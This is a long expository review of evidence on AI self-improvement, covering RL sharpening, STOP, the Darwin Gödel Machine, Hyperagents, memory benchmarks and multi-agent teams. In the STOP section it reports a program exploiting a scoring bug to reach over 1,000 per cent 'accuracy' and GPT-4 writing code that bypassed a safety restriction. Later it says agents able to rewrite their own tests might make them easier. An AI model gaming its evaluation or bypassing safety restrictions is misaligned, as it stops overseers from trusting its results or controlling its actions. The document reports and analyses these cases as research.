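Suppose a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that 64 tries all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 per cent. With 64 tries and a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, the model succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. If training raised its success rate on a single try to 96 per cent, one try would succeed as often as 64 did before. This would save a lot of computing power, but the model could produce the answer before the training.

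Sharpening has its own utility problem, because the training also takes computing power. With a checker that stops each model at its first correct answer, the original model needs 20 tries on average and the sharpened one needs about one. If the training uses as much computing power as 10,000 tries, it produces a net saving only after the model has faced more than 500 such problems.

Saving computing power can still let a model do things it previously could not do in practice. Suppose a harder problem requires five steps, and the model gets each one right 5 per cent of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 3.2 million tries. If sharpening on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 60 per cent, it will solve the harder problem on about 8 per cent of tries, and 64 tries will almost always be enough. In Dietterich's terms, this is comparable to symbol-level learning,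 because the model could always have produced the solution. But a laboratory that can run only a few hundred tries now gets solutions it would almost certainly not have found before.

The example assumes the harder problem needs only steps the model can already take. If it needs a step the model never takes, sharpening the others won't help.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do

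AI companies train models to reason using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method closely related to sharpening. The model tries to solve problems, and a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs tests on the code. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. Many researchers believed this taught models new ways to reason, such as reflecting on their own work, much as earlier game-playing programs had discovered new strategies.

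Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model that has learned to solve new problems should stay ahead of the original, or base, model however many tries both get. If training has only made it more reliable on problems the base model could sometimes solve, the base model should catch up as k increases.

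Given enough tries, the base model can overtake the trained model. Suppose the base model solves problem A on 10 per cent of tries and problem B on 5 per cent, while the trained model solves A on 90 per cent and never solves B. With one try per problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 7.5 per cent. With 64 tries per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

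Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. They compared openly available base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions that had undergone reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

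The pattern also appeared during training. In one run, the share of training problems the model solved on a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

A model with hundreds of tries might guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on some of the hardest ones. On one set, the base model answered 25 very hard questions correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used correct reasoning. The trained model also answered 25, with correct reasoning for 23. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because guessed code would almost never pass every test.

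Yue and colleagues also tried six versions of the training algorithm. All six left a gap of more than 40 percentage points between what the trained model solved in one try and what the base model solved in 256, so by this measure none came close to making full use of what the base model could already do. Allowing more attempts per problem during training helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one when both were given enough tries at test time.

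These results are good evidence that the training methods tested mostly sharpened the models. The broader claim, that all of a trained model's reasoning is already present in its base model, is less secure. One piece of evidence for it is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this analysis covered only two problems. The results also depend on how many tries each model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of tries, even a program that chose words at random would produce a correct solution. They sensibly stopped at numbers of tries that a laboratory could practically run, but this means that the measured limit of a model's ability depends on the computing available.

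Yue and colleagues left open the possibility that reinforcement learning could teach a model something new. They suggested that existing methods might explore too few unusual solutions, or might need to let models act and see the results over several steps. AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can take a system far beyond its starting ability in a game. But a language model has a much larger range of possible answers, and its training so far favours the kinds it already tends to give.

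One method, distillation, did extend what the models could do. It trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of tries they tested. However, its new abilities came from the stronger model, so this was a transfer of knowledge between models.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more recent result that fits this explanation. Its method first has a model try problems repeatedly to find those at the edge of its ability. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems and on harder ones, and reinforcement learning makes the new ways of reasoning more reliable. With three families of base model, the method raised the share of problems solved in one try and the share solved within 256 tries. Training that includes reinforcement learning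 can therefore take a model beyond its base model's range, at least up to 256 tries. But the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a model can go beyond that range by practising alone.

This suggests that retraining on the copies' own output would be useful but limited in the imaginary laboratory. If the copies propose a good experiment one time in 20, sharpening could make them do so much more often. That could greatly speed up their research, provided there is a way to identify the good proposals.

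### What an outside checker adds

In the example of 64 tries, much of the success depends on the checker. Without it, the laboratory would have to pick one of the 64 answers at random, which would succeed only 5 per cent of the time.

Dietterich explains what the checker contributes by splitting a problem-solving program into a generator that proposes solutions and a test that recognises correct ones. The test contains knowledge that the generator lacks. He describes symbol-level learning as building parts of the test into the generator, so that it stops proposing solutions that are bound to fail.

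Sorting is his simplest example. A crude program could sort ten numbers by generating all of the roughly 3.6 million possible orders and testing whether each is ascending. Part of the test is that the smallest number comes first. If the generator always puts the smallest number first, only about 360,000 orders remain. Applying the same idea to the second number, the third and so on produces an efficient sorting method. Sharpening resembles this process, except that training adjusts the model's weights instead of rewriting its code, and nobody can be sure that the model has learned the whole test.

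A model doesn't always need an outside checker, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A model that can't find the prime factors of 8,633 may still be able to multiply 89 by 97. It could propose many pairs of numbers, keep the pair that multiplies to 8,633 and train on the result.

If a model can't check its own answers, sharpening can make it worse. Suppose it gives the correct answer on 5 per cent of tries and one particular wrong answer on 30 per cent, with the rest scattered among other mistakes. If it treats its most common answer as the best one, it will train itself to give that wrong answer more often, and the correct one may disappear. With an outside checker that recognises the correct answer, training would make the correct answer more common instead.

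Outside checkers supply different kinds of information. A program that checks proofs works out the consequences of rules the model may already have learned, so it saves the model computation but adds no information about the world. An answer key can contain facts the model never learned. Dietterich notes that for some problems nobody can write a complete test in advance, because part of the test depends on information that isn't available yet, such as the result of an experiment.

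AI research has many problems of this kind. Training the copies on the results of their experiments would give them knowledge they could not have reached by reorganising what they already knew.

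## Notes, skills and code around an unchanged model

Besides retraining the model, the 100 copies in the imaginary laboratory could keep the result of an experiment by writing it in their shared notes (c) or building it into their scaffold (b). Either method costs much less than training a model, and an engineer can undo it by restoring an old file.

### One cycle of improvement

An agent that improves its own scaffold usually repeats five steps:

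1. The agent attempts a set of tasks.
2. The scaffold records what the agent did and how well it scored.
3. The agent reads the records and edits its notes, code or skills. A skill is a saved procedure, such as a list of instructions or a short program, that the agent can reuse on similar tasks.
4. The edited agent attempts some test tasks.
5. The scaffold keeps the edit if it helped and otherwise discards it, and the next cycle starts from what remains.

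A practitioner's blog post with the same title as Yudkowsky's, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an agent that worked this way for 17 hours and used about $50 of computing. The agent edited the scaffold around the model Kimi K3, which completed 69 of 89 tasks in a command-line test at first and 79 by the end. The new scaffold was better at retrying failed steps, detecting when the model was repeating itself and managing the programs it had started.

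An agent that only retries a failed task may succeed, but it will be no better prepared for the next one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* distinguishes spending more computation on one answer from making a lasting change, and it includes external memory among the things that can change.

The agent also needs a way to store its experience. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn in unfamiliar environments, compares several. One method copies the full history of earlier attempts into every new prompt and drops the oldest when they no longer fit. Another, Reflexion, has the model write short lessons after each attempt. Agent Workflow Memory saves sequences of steps, but only from successful attempts. That would suit an agent that files invoices better than one that works in a research laboratory, where a record of what failed can save months.

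### STOP, an improver that rewrites itself

In 2023, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this cycle to the code that does the improving. They wrote a short program called the seed improver. It takes any other program, asks a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. Since the seed improver is itself a program, it can also take its own code as the program to improve:

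I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L).

Here I(t) is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which never changes. An improver's score, û, is the average quality of the programs it produces on practice tasks. The previous improver appears twice because it works on itself.

The practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and a program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as keeping the few best solutions and building on each of them.

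Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from the fourth round on five kinds of problem they had not used to develop it, and it beat the seed improver on all five. The average score on one kind of logic problem rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent, but on a problem of assigning facilities to locations it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent.

The method's results depended heavily on the model. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 often generated reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and only 12 per cent of its runs produced a gain of at least 3 per cent.

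Zelikman and colleagues wrote that STOP "is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model stays the same. It passes the simplest recursion test, since each round uses the improver that the previous round produced. The revised improver also outperformed the seed improver on new problems, a comparison that serves as a fixed-improver control. They did not test R2, which also requires a control version that the parent writes without its acquired knowledge. They noted that an improver can get better at the practice tasks without getting better at improving itself.

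STOP also showed why an agent should not be able to edit its own test. A mistake in the scoring code let one program score over 1,000 per cent "accuracy" by returning its predictions in the wrong format. GPT-4 also wrote code that appeared to bypass a safety restriction in 0.42 per cent of 10,000 attempts to improve the seed improver, and adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

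Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a test score. Their system starts with one coding agent, built on a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. It keeps an archive of every working agent it produces, and each of its 80 rounds goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring.
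2. The parent studies the record of its own performance on a coding test and describes one feature that would help.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. This turned out to be useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

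On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The Polyglot result is a fairer estimate than the best agent's 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search.

The agents gave themselves better tools, such as one that shows a few lines of a file instead of all of it. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best. The extra attempts use more computing power per task, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from a better method.

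In a control run, the original agent made every edit, however good its descendants had become. Progress came early and then tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence that revising the improver helped but, for the same reason as with STOP, it doesn't test R2.

The agents could not edit the outer loop, which maintains the archive and chooses the parents. People had also written the step that turns an agent's record into an instruction for the next edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several related systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. That comes closer to measuring the agent's ability to improve than its own test score does.

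### Hyperagents, where the editing procedure can change

The Darwin Gödel Machine practises coding, which happens to be the skill it needs to edit itself, so an agent that gets better at its tasks should also get better at changing itself. An agent that practised writing poetry would not have this advantage. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, set out to remove this dependence on coding tasks.

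A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as judging a research paper. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code. For example, it might add a file in which it records what each earlier edit achieved. The next version of the meta agent can then use that file when it makes another edit.

The starting version was deliberately crude. The task agent called the model once and returned the answer. The meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code, and it could look up earlier results and the number of rounds left. It could change almost everything in the scaffold, including prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the model. It had no control over the model itself, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents.

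In the main experiment, the system worked on two tasks at once for 100 rounds, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues repeated the run five times. One task was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. The other was to write a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. During the search, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write them for raising the robot's body as high as possible, which they had never practised.

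| System | Paper review (share correct) | Robot reward design (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Same, but the original meta agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Same, but without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to the tasks by people | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.63 | 0.348 |

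The scores are medians on test papers and a robot task that the agents did not see during the search. Hyperagents did significantly better than the two stripped-down versions and the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its lead over the adapted version was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that Hyperagents did about as well without people tailoring it to each task.

The paper review score rose from 0 to 0.71, but the gain over guessing is about 20 percentage points. There are only two possible answers, and one version that accepted 99 per cent of papers was still right 49 per cent of the time. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model knew nothing about papers. A control that stays at zero has most likely never corrected the format, so its score is little evidence of how well a fixed improver would do after correcting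 it.

The robot task is better evidence. A reward for height alone teaches the robot to stand up straight, and the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often got no further than that. Hyperagents nearly always found rewards that taught the robot to jump. On Polyglot, where the original Darwin Gödel Machine had a natural advantage, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to that of the original system.

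Some of the edits improved how the meta agent itself worked. Without being told to, it wrote code to track scores across versions and created a memory file for its conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many good ones, while version 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and it proposed combining them. The file resembles the imaginary laboratory's shared notes on failed experiments, except that the meta agent set it up itself.

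### Whether the improved editor worked on a new task

To test whether the meta agents had become better improvers in general, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved them to a task that was new to them, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader, during which it could not edit itself. The researchers moved the two parts of the hyperagent separately.

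| Part carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in share of correct grades | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. But meta agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost no gain on the same task, which suggests that what they had learned was specific to the old tasks.

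This is the best evidence from the three systems that a revised improver can make better improvements. It comes close to meeting the first half of R2, which requires a successor to beat its parent on new problems, but the comparison here is with a much earlier ancestor. The evidence is weaker because the experiment gave each meta agent the same number of rounds but not the same computing power, and an evolved agent may call the model more often in each round. The original meta agent was also a very weak baseline. It began with a grader that scored zero because of its output format, which a competent programmer could probably have fixed in minutes, but in four of the five runs 50 rounds of editing raised the score by at most one percentage point.

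The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the systems edit themselves freely for 200 rounds, those that started with the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. In all their settings, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The systems that started with experience improved faster at first, but there was no clear sign that they ended up performing better.

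The system improved less when it started from a good design. Starting from a grader that experts had designed, it raised the grader's accuracy on the full set of solutions from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. In another experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Its rules scored 0.491 on average, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' rule. Five runs were too few to rule out chance in either comparison.

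Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accordingly claim useful improvements to the improver, but not self-accelerating progress.

### How much stored experience helps

Hyperagents made good use of its records, but other agents often fail to. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants that keep notes and skills from one session to the next. Each of the 26 scenarios is a series of sessions. The researchers wipe the assistant's short-term context between sessions, so it can remember only what it saved. They ran the later sessions twice, with and without access to the saved material, and kept the model, instructions, tools and grading the same. Xue and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks of saved skills, such as SkillsBench, did not make this comparison.

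All seven models tested with an agent framework called Hermes did better with memory. Their overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.13 to 0.24, but the gain varied a lot with the kind of task.

| What the assistant had to do | Gain from memory across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact or preference | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Use a correction instead of the older information | 0.12 to 0.36 |
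| Repeat a technical procedure with several steps | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Look up stored information at the right moment | 0.05 to 0.11 |

Research depends on all four, but the weak results on procedures and timely lookup are the most worrying for a laboratory that relies on notes. A record of a failed experiment is useless if the copy of the model planning the next one doesn't check it. Xue and colleagues found in the logs that the assistants often drafted a plan before consulting their notes, and that they left procedures in old transcripts instead of saving them as skills.

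Memory can also make an agent worse. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, four existing frameworks changed the overall score by between −0.08 and 0.13. Agent-Zero, the only one whose overall score fell, scored 0.27 lower on recalling facts with access to its memory than without it.

A larger gain from memory doesn't necessarily mean a better assistant, either. When Xue and colleagues made Hermes check its records before answering any question that depended on them, the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17. This happened because the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55, while the score without memory fell further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. Studies that use a frozen-knowledge control should therefore report both scores as well as the difference.

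PAST-Bench withholds saved experience much as that control does, but it measures how well an assistant does its tasks, not how well it makes improvements. It doesn't test R1, and Xue and colleagues call what they measured a foundation for RSI rather than full RSI.

### Whether the fixed model sets a ceiling

Whether STOP counts as full RSI depends on whether the "self" is the model or the whole agent. A stronger objection is that the unchanged model limits how far such an agent could improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that their system is "inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying FM" (the foundation model, or large pretrained model, inside it). The model proposes every edit, so a scaffold can't use an idea that the model never produces.

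Two results fit this view. STOP worked with GPT-4 but failed with weaker models. With the same scaffold, the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench tasks running on o3-mini and 59.5 per cent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

But nobody knows where the limit is, and it may be well above what the model can do in a single answer. A scaffold can make the model try many times, test its code and keep a record of the results. It can also contain any program the model can write. A model that plays chess badly could write a chess program that beats it, and the agent would then play well without any change to the weights. The limit is therefore closer to what the model can build and recognise as useful than to what it can do unaided. More computing power may also raise the limit, and Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a larger budget and a better scaffold might make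 up for some of a poor model's weaknesses.

The levelling off in Hyperagents can't be attributed to the unchanged model alone, because the tasks and the evaluator were fixed too. The practitioner's *Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the evaluator as the more important limit. By its definition, a system improves itself recursively only if it also sets itself harder tests that it still can't cheat, and no public system does this. This is stricter than R1 or R2, which require only that the improver get better by a standard it doesn't control. The stricter definition does identify a real problem, since an agent that has passed every test can't tell which further edits would help. But an agent that could rewrite its tests might make them easier, as the inflated scores in STOP suggest.

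Improvements to a scaffold can also outlast the model that made them. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of tasks with the original simple scaffold, no more than its predecessor had. It solved 59.5 per cent with the scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed using the older model. A laboratory could therefore keep adding to these improvements as it replaces its models.

The strongest reply to the ceiling argument is that a better scaffold might help produce better weights. If the 100 copies do better research with their new tools and notes, they may find a better way to train the next model, which could then improve the scaffold further. Changes (b) and (c) would contribute to change (e), and the ceiling would rise with each new model.

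In some early examples, agents improve how models are trained. The practitioner's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a project by Karpathy in which an agent changes training code, trains a small model for a few minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. In about 700 experiments, the agent found around 20 changes that also worked on larger models. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. But a model at that level can't do AI research, so the improved model could not replace the agent that improved it.

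AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which models propose programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, comes closer to completing the loop. The same post reports that it made one piece of the code used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. If that piece took up a tenth of the training time, the whole run would finish only about 2 per cent sooner. The speedup would make the next Gemini better at research only if Google used the time saved to train it for longer or to run more experiments.

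## Sharing knowledge and specialising among agents

A tool or note that helps one agent may help others too. The 100 copies in the imaginary laboratory could gain from one another in three ways, each limited by something different. They could copy what one has learned to all the rest (c), take on different tasks and build up different knowledge (d), or combine partial results that none could have completed alone.

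### Three ways to gain from other agents

Suppose each of 100 copies runs a different experiment and learns one useful fact. If they all write their facts in the shared notes, every copy can use 100 facts instead of one. Copying facts can give every agent what the group already knows, but after that, more copying adds nothing until an agent runs new experiments.

AI systems can copy knowledge far more easily than people, who may take years to learn what a colleague knows. *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent made of many small "experts" that all run the same program but have different memories. Engineers can enlarge the agent by copying an expert, without any retraining. But experts that start with the same memory and receive the same input all do the same thing, so Rosa and colleagues had to make them differ, for example by giving each a random starting memory.

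Language models are less uniform because their output is partly random. Even so, copies that read the same notes may propose much the same experiments. If the laboratory shares its knowledge too thoroughly, the copies could stop discovering different things.

Specialisation keeps the copies different. A copy that only analyses failed training runs doesn't have to search everything the laboratory has written, and several specialists can work at once. People also specialise because practice makes them better at a job, but a copy of a model doesn't improve with practice unless it saves notes or changes its weights. Assigning it the role of statistician doesn't teach it statistics. The gain from specialising therefore depends on how well the work can be divided, and the specialists have to spend some of their time explaining their results to one another.

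Combining results seems to offer the most, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of findings. 100 findings can be paired in 4,950 ways, and 200 findings in 19,900. But most pairs will be useless, and somebody has to test them. If one pair in 500 is useful, 100 findings contain about ten useful pairs, and a laboratory that can test 50 pairs a month would need more than eight years to test all 4,950. That laboratory would gain more from better judgement about which pairs to test than from more findings. It might not need a group of agents, since a single copy that could read all 100 findings and use them well could look for combinations by itself.

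### How large a team should be

Firms often become more efficient as they grow, then less efficient when they get too large. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies this idea to teams of AI agents. It suggests comparing designs that differ by one agent to see whether the extra agent's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

In a hypothetical example, each agent in a team of n produces

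n^0.3 − 0.02n.

The first term is the benefit of specialising, which rises by about 23 per cent whenever the team doubles. The second term is the overhead of coordination, such as reading messages and waiting for other agents' results. It rises by 0.02 for each agent whenever another joins.

| Agents in the team | Benefit of specialising | Cost of coordination | Output per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
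| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 48 | 3.19 | 0.96 | 2.23 |
| 100 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 200 | 4.90 | 4.00 | 0.90 |

Output per agent peaks at about 2.2 in a team of 48. The 100 copies would therefore produce about 198 in total as one team, but about 223 as two teams of 50. With 1,000 copies, the laboratory could run 20 teams of 50 and produce ten times as much, but no copy would produce more than before.

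If better software halved the output each agent loses to coordination, to 0.01n, output per agent would peak at 3.0 in a team of about 129. New knowledge could have a similar effect by giving agents more to specialise in. If it doubled the benefit of specialising and left the coordination loss at 0.02n, output per agent would again peak with about 129 agents, at about 6.0.

This could create a feedback loop, in which larger teams discover more and their discoveries make even larger teams worthwhile. But a single improvement in coordination gives only a one-off gain. In this example, each halving of coordination overhead raises peak output per agent by about 35 per cent. With the benefit of specialising fixed, output per agent can keep growing only if the agents keep reducing that overhead, and each halving might be harder than the last.

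The numbers here are invented, and real teams may work best at very different sizes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measures how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) agents use when they develop applications together. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as teams grew. This is evidence that coordination overhead can become important in quite small teams. But token use doesn't measure the quality of the application, so the team that builds the best one could be larger or smaller.

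### Gans on specialist AIs

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals. He bases this on the idea that mental work goes better when people divide it, which he traces to Charles Babbage in 1832. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might build one specialist to find new sources of metal and another to take resources from people.

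Gans uses this assumption to argue that such an AI may be less dangerous than it seems. In his model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. On his assumption, to become strong enough to take everything from humanity, as many people fear, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a specialist whose goal is to gain power. This specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and keep all the resources for itself. The paperclip AI would have the same trouble controlling its specialist that people have controlling AI, so it would choose not to switch the specialist on.

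This reasoning works only if an AI can't improve alone, which Gans assumes without proof. Babbage's idea supports a weaker claim, that specialists improve faster. Gans allows that an AI could become more creative and more powerful by itself, but says that specialisation is the better path. If an AI can gain power alone, even slowly, it doesn't need the dangerous specialist. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by editing their own scaffolds, without specialists that had their own goals.

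A specialist also needs a different task, but not necessarily a different final goal. One copy in the laboratory could read results and another could write code while both try to produce a better model. It might be hard to check that they share this aim, but dividing the work doesn't by itself put them in conflict. Gans gives a good reason for an AI to be wary of building a powerful helper it can't control, but much less reason to think it must build one to improve.

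### Alexander's proof about machines that design machines

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives a mathematical argument against an intelligence explosion. He proves that, on his measure of intelligence and under certain conditions, a machine is always more intelligent than any machine it designs. He notes that the proof has a gap when several machines work together.

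Alexander's measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2 and ω². Short computer programs can stand for many of these ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the programs for all the finite numbers stands for ω. Reaching larger ordinals requires noticing a pattern and finding a way to go beyond it, which he thinks takes more and more intelligence.

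He imagines shutting a machine away from the world and giving it for ever to state everything it knows. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those for which it knows a program. Suppose machine A knows the code of machine B and also knows that B never believes anything false. The proof then goes as follows:

1. From B's code, A can write a program that lists every ordinal program B will ever recognise.
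2. Because A knows that B is truthful, it knows that everything on the list really does stand for an ordinal.
3. A's listing program therefore stands for an ordinal too, and this ordinal is larger than any on the list.
4. A knows an ordinal larger than every ordinal B knows, so A scores higher.

A designer would normally know the code of the machine it designs and would want that machine to be truthful. Alexander concludes that, under these assumptions, no machine can design a more intelligent one. He also shows, without relying on his measure of intelligence, that there can't be an endless chain of machines in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful.

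The proof is sound, but its assumptions are far from how people build AI. Alexander's machines have unlimited time, like Dietterich's ideal chess player, so a successor that thinks a million times faster would not score higher on this measure for its speed. AlphaZero's programmers knew its code, but it could still beat them at chess.

Truthfulness is an even bigger problem. A laboratory has a complete copy of its model's weights, so it knows the code in the sense the proof requires. But it doesn't know that the model is always right. It only has test results suggesting that the model is usually right, and the proof doesn't apply to a designer in that position. The result about endless chains matters little in practice either, because it would allow a chain of a million machines.

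Suppose the machines S and T each write half the code of a new machine, U, without showing it to the other. Neither knows all of U's code, so the proof doesn't apply, and U could be more intelligent than both. Alexander compares this to the biological principle that organisms can't go on reproducing asexually for ever.

He shows only that his proof does not apply to collaboration, not that collaboration would work. This exception also depends on S and T withholding knowledge, whereas sharing knowledge is supposed to make groups effective. A single agent that knew everything either S or T knows would know U's whole code. If it also knew that U is truthful, it would have to be more intelligent than U. So U might be more intelligent than either designer alone without surpassing their combined knowledge.

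### One agent against a team with the same budget

A team of agents often does better than one agent simply because it does more reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled for this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving both the same number of reasoning tokens.

They expected the single agent to do at least as well, because the data processing inequality also applies to messages between agents. A team's notes on some material can't contain more information about the answer than the material itself. If four agents each summarise ten pages for a fifth, the fifth can't know more about the answer than an agent that read all 40 pages and made perfect use of them.

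Real models don't make perfect use of what they read. They can overlook a fact in the middle of a long document or be distracted by irrelevant text. Tran and Kiela show that in such cases a team that filters or divides the material could do better than one agent. As with a single model, the inequality doesn't account for the work of reasoning, and it doesn't apply if team members look up new documents or run experiments.

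Tran and Kiela tested models from three families on questions that require linking several facts, such as identifying a person, then their birthplace, then something about that place. They compared a single agent with five team designs, including debates, specialised roles and a chain of agents that each passed work to the next. The single agent did best, or about as well as the best team, at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent correct, compared with 38.0 per cent for debate and 37.6 per cent for the chain.

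These averages are close, but some individual results differ from the overall pattern. With 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60.0 per cent of one set of questions alone and 66.0 per cent in a chain or a debate. But Tran and Kiela found that this family of models followed the token budget differently when working alone and in teams, which can make teams look better than they are. The results are good evidence that splitting a chain of reasoning among agents rarely helps, but they only cover questions that a single agent can take in at once.

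### Which work divides well

Agents that act over many steps face a different problem, because each has to keep up with what the others have changed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this by comparing one agent with four types of team, across nine models and six kinds of task. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some they talked to one another, and in others a coordinator assigned the work and checked it.

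| Task | Success with one agent | Success with the best type of team | Change across the four types of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.347 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | 0.664 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | 0.350 | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | 0.511 | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.346 | −70% to −39% |

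Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3 per cent, so the benefit depended almost entirely on the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while a second studied company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of steps before it had looked at enough.

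Minecraft planning shows why using a team of agents can make results worse. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between agents left it fewer tokens for planning.

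Checking answers also mattered. When agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, they succeeded on 37.0 per cent of tasks on average, against 46.6 per cent for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues found that using a team tended to stop improving results once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. If this holds more widely, a better model may gain less from working in a team than its predecessor did on the same work. Better agents therefore may not automatically make better teams, although they can also take on harder work, where a team may help again.

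These results come from teams of no more than four agents. Two of the six tests used only 20 tasks each, and the strongest models date from 2025. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains just over a third of the variation in results that were not used to fit it, though it identified the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time.

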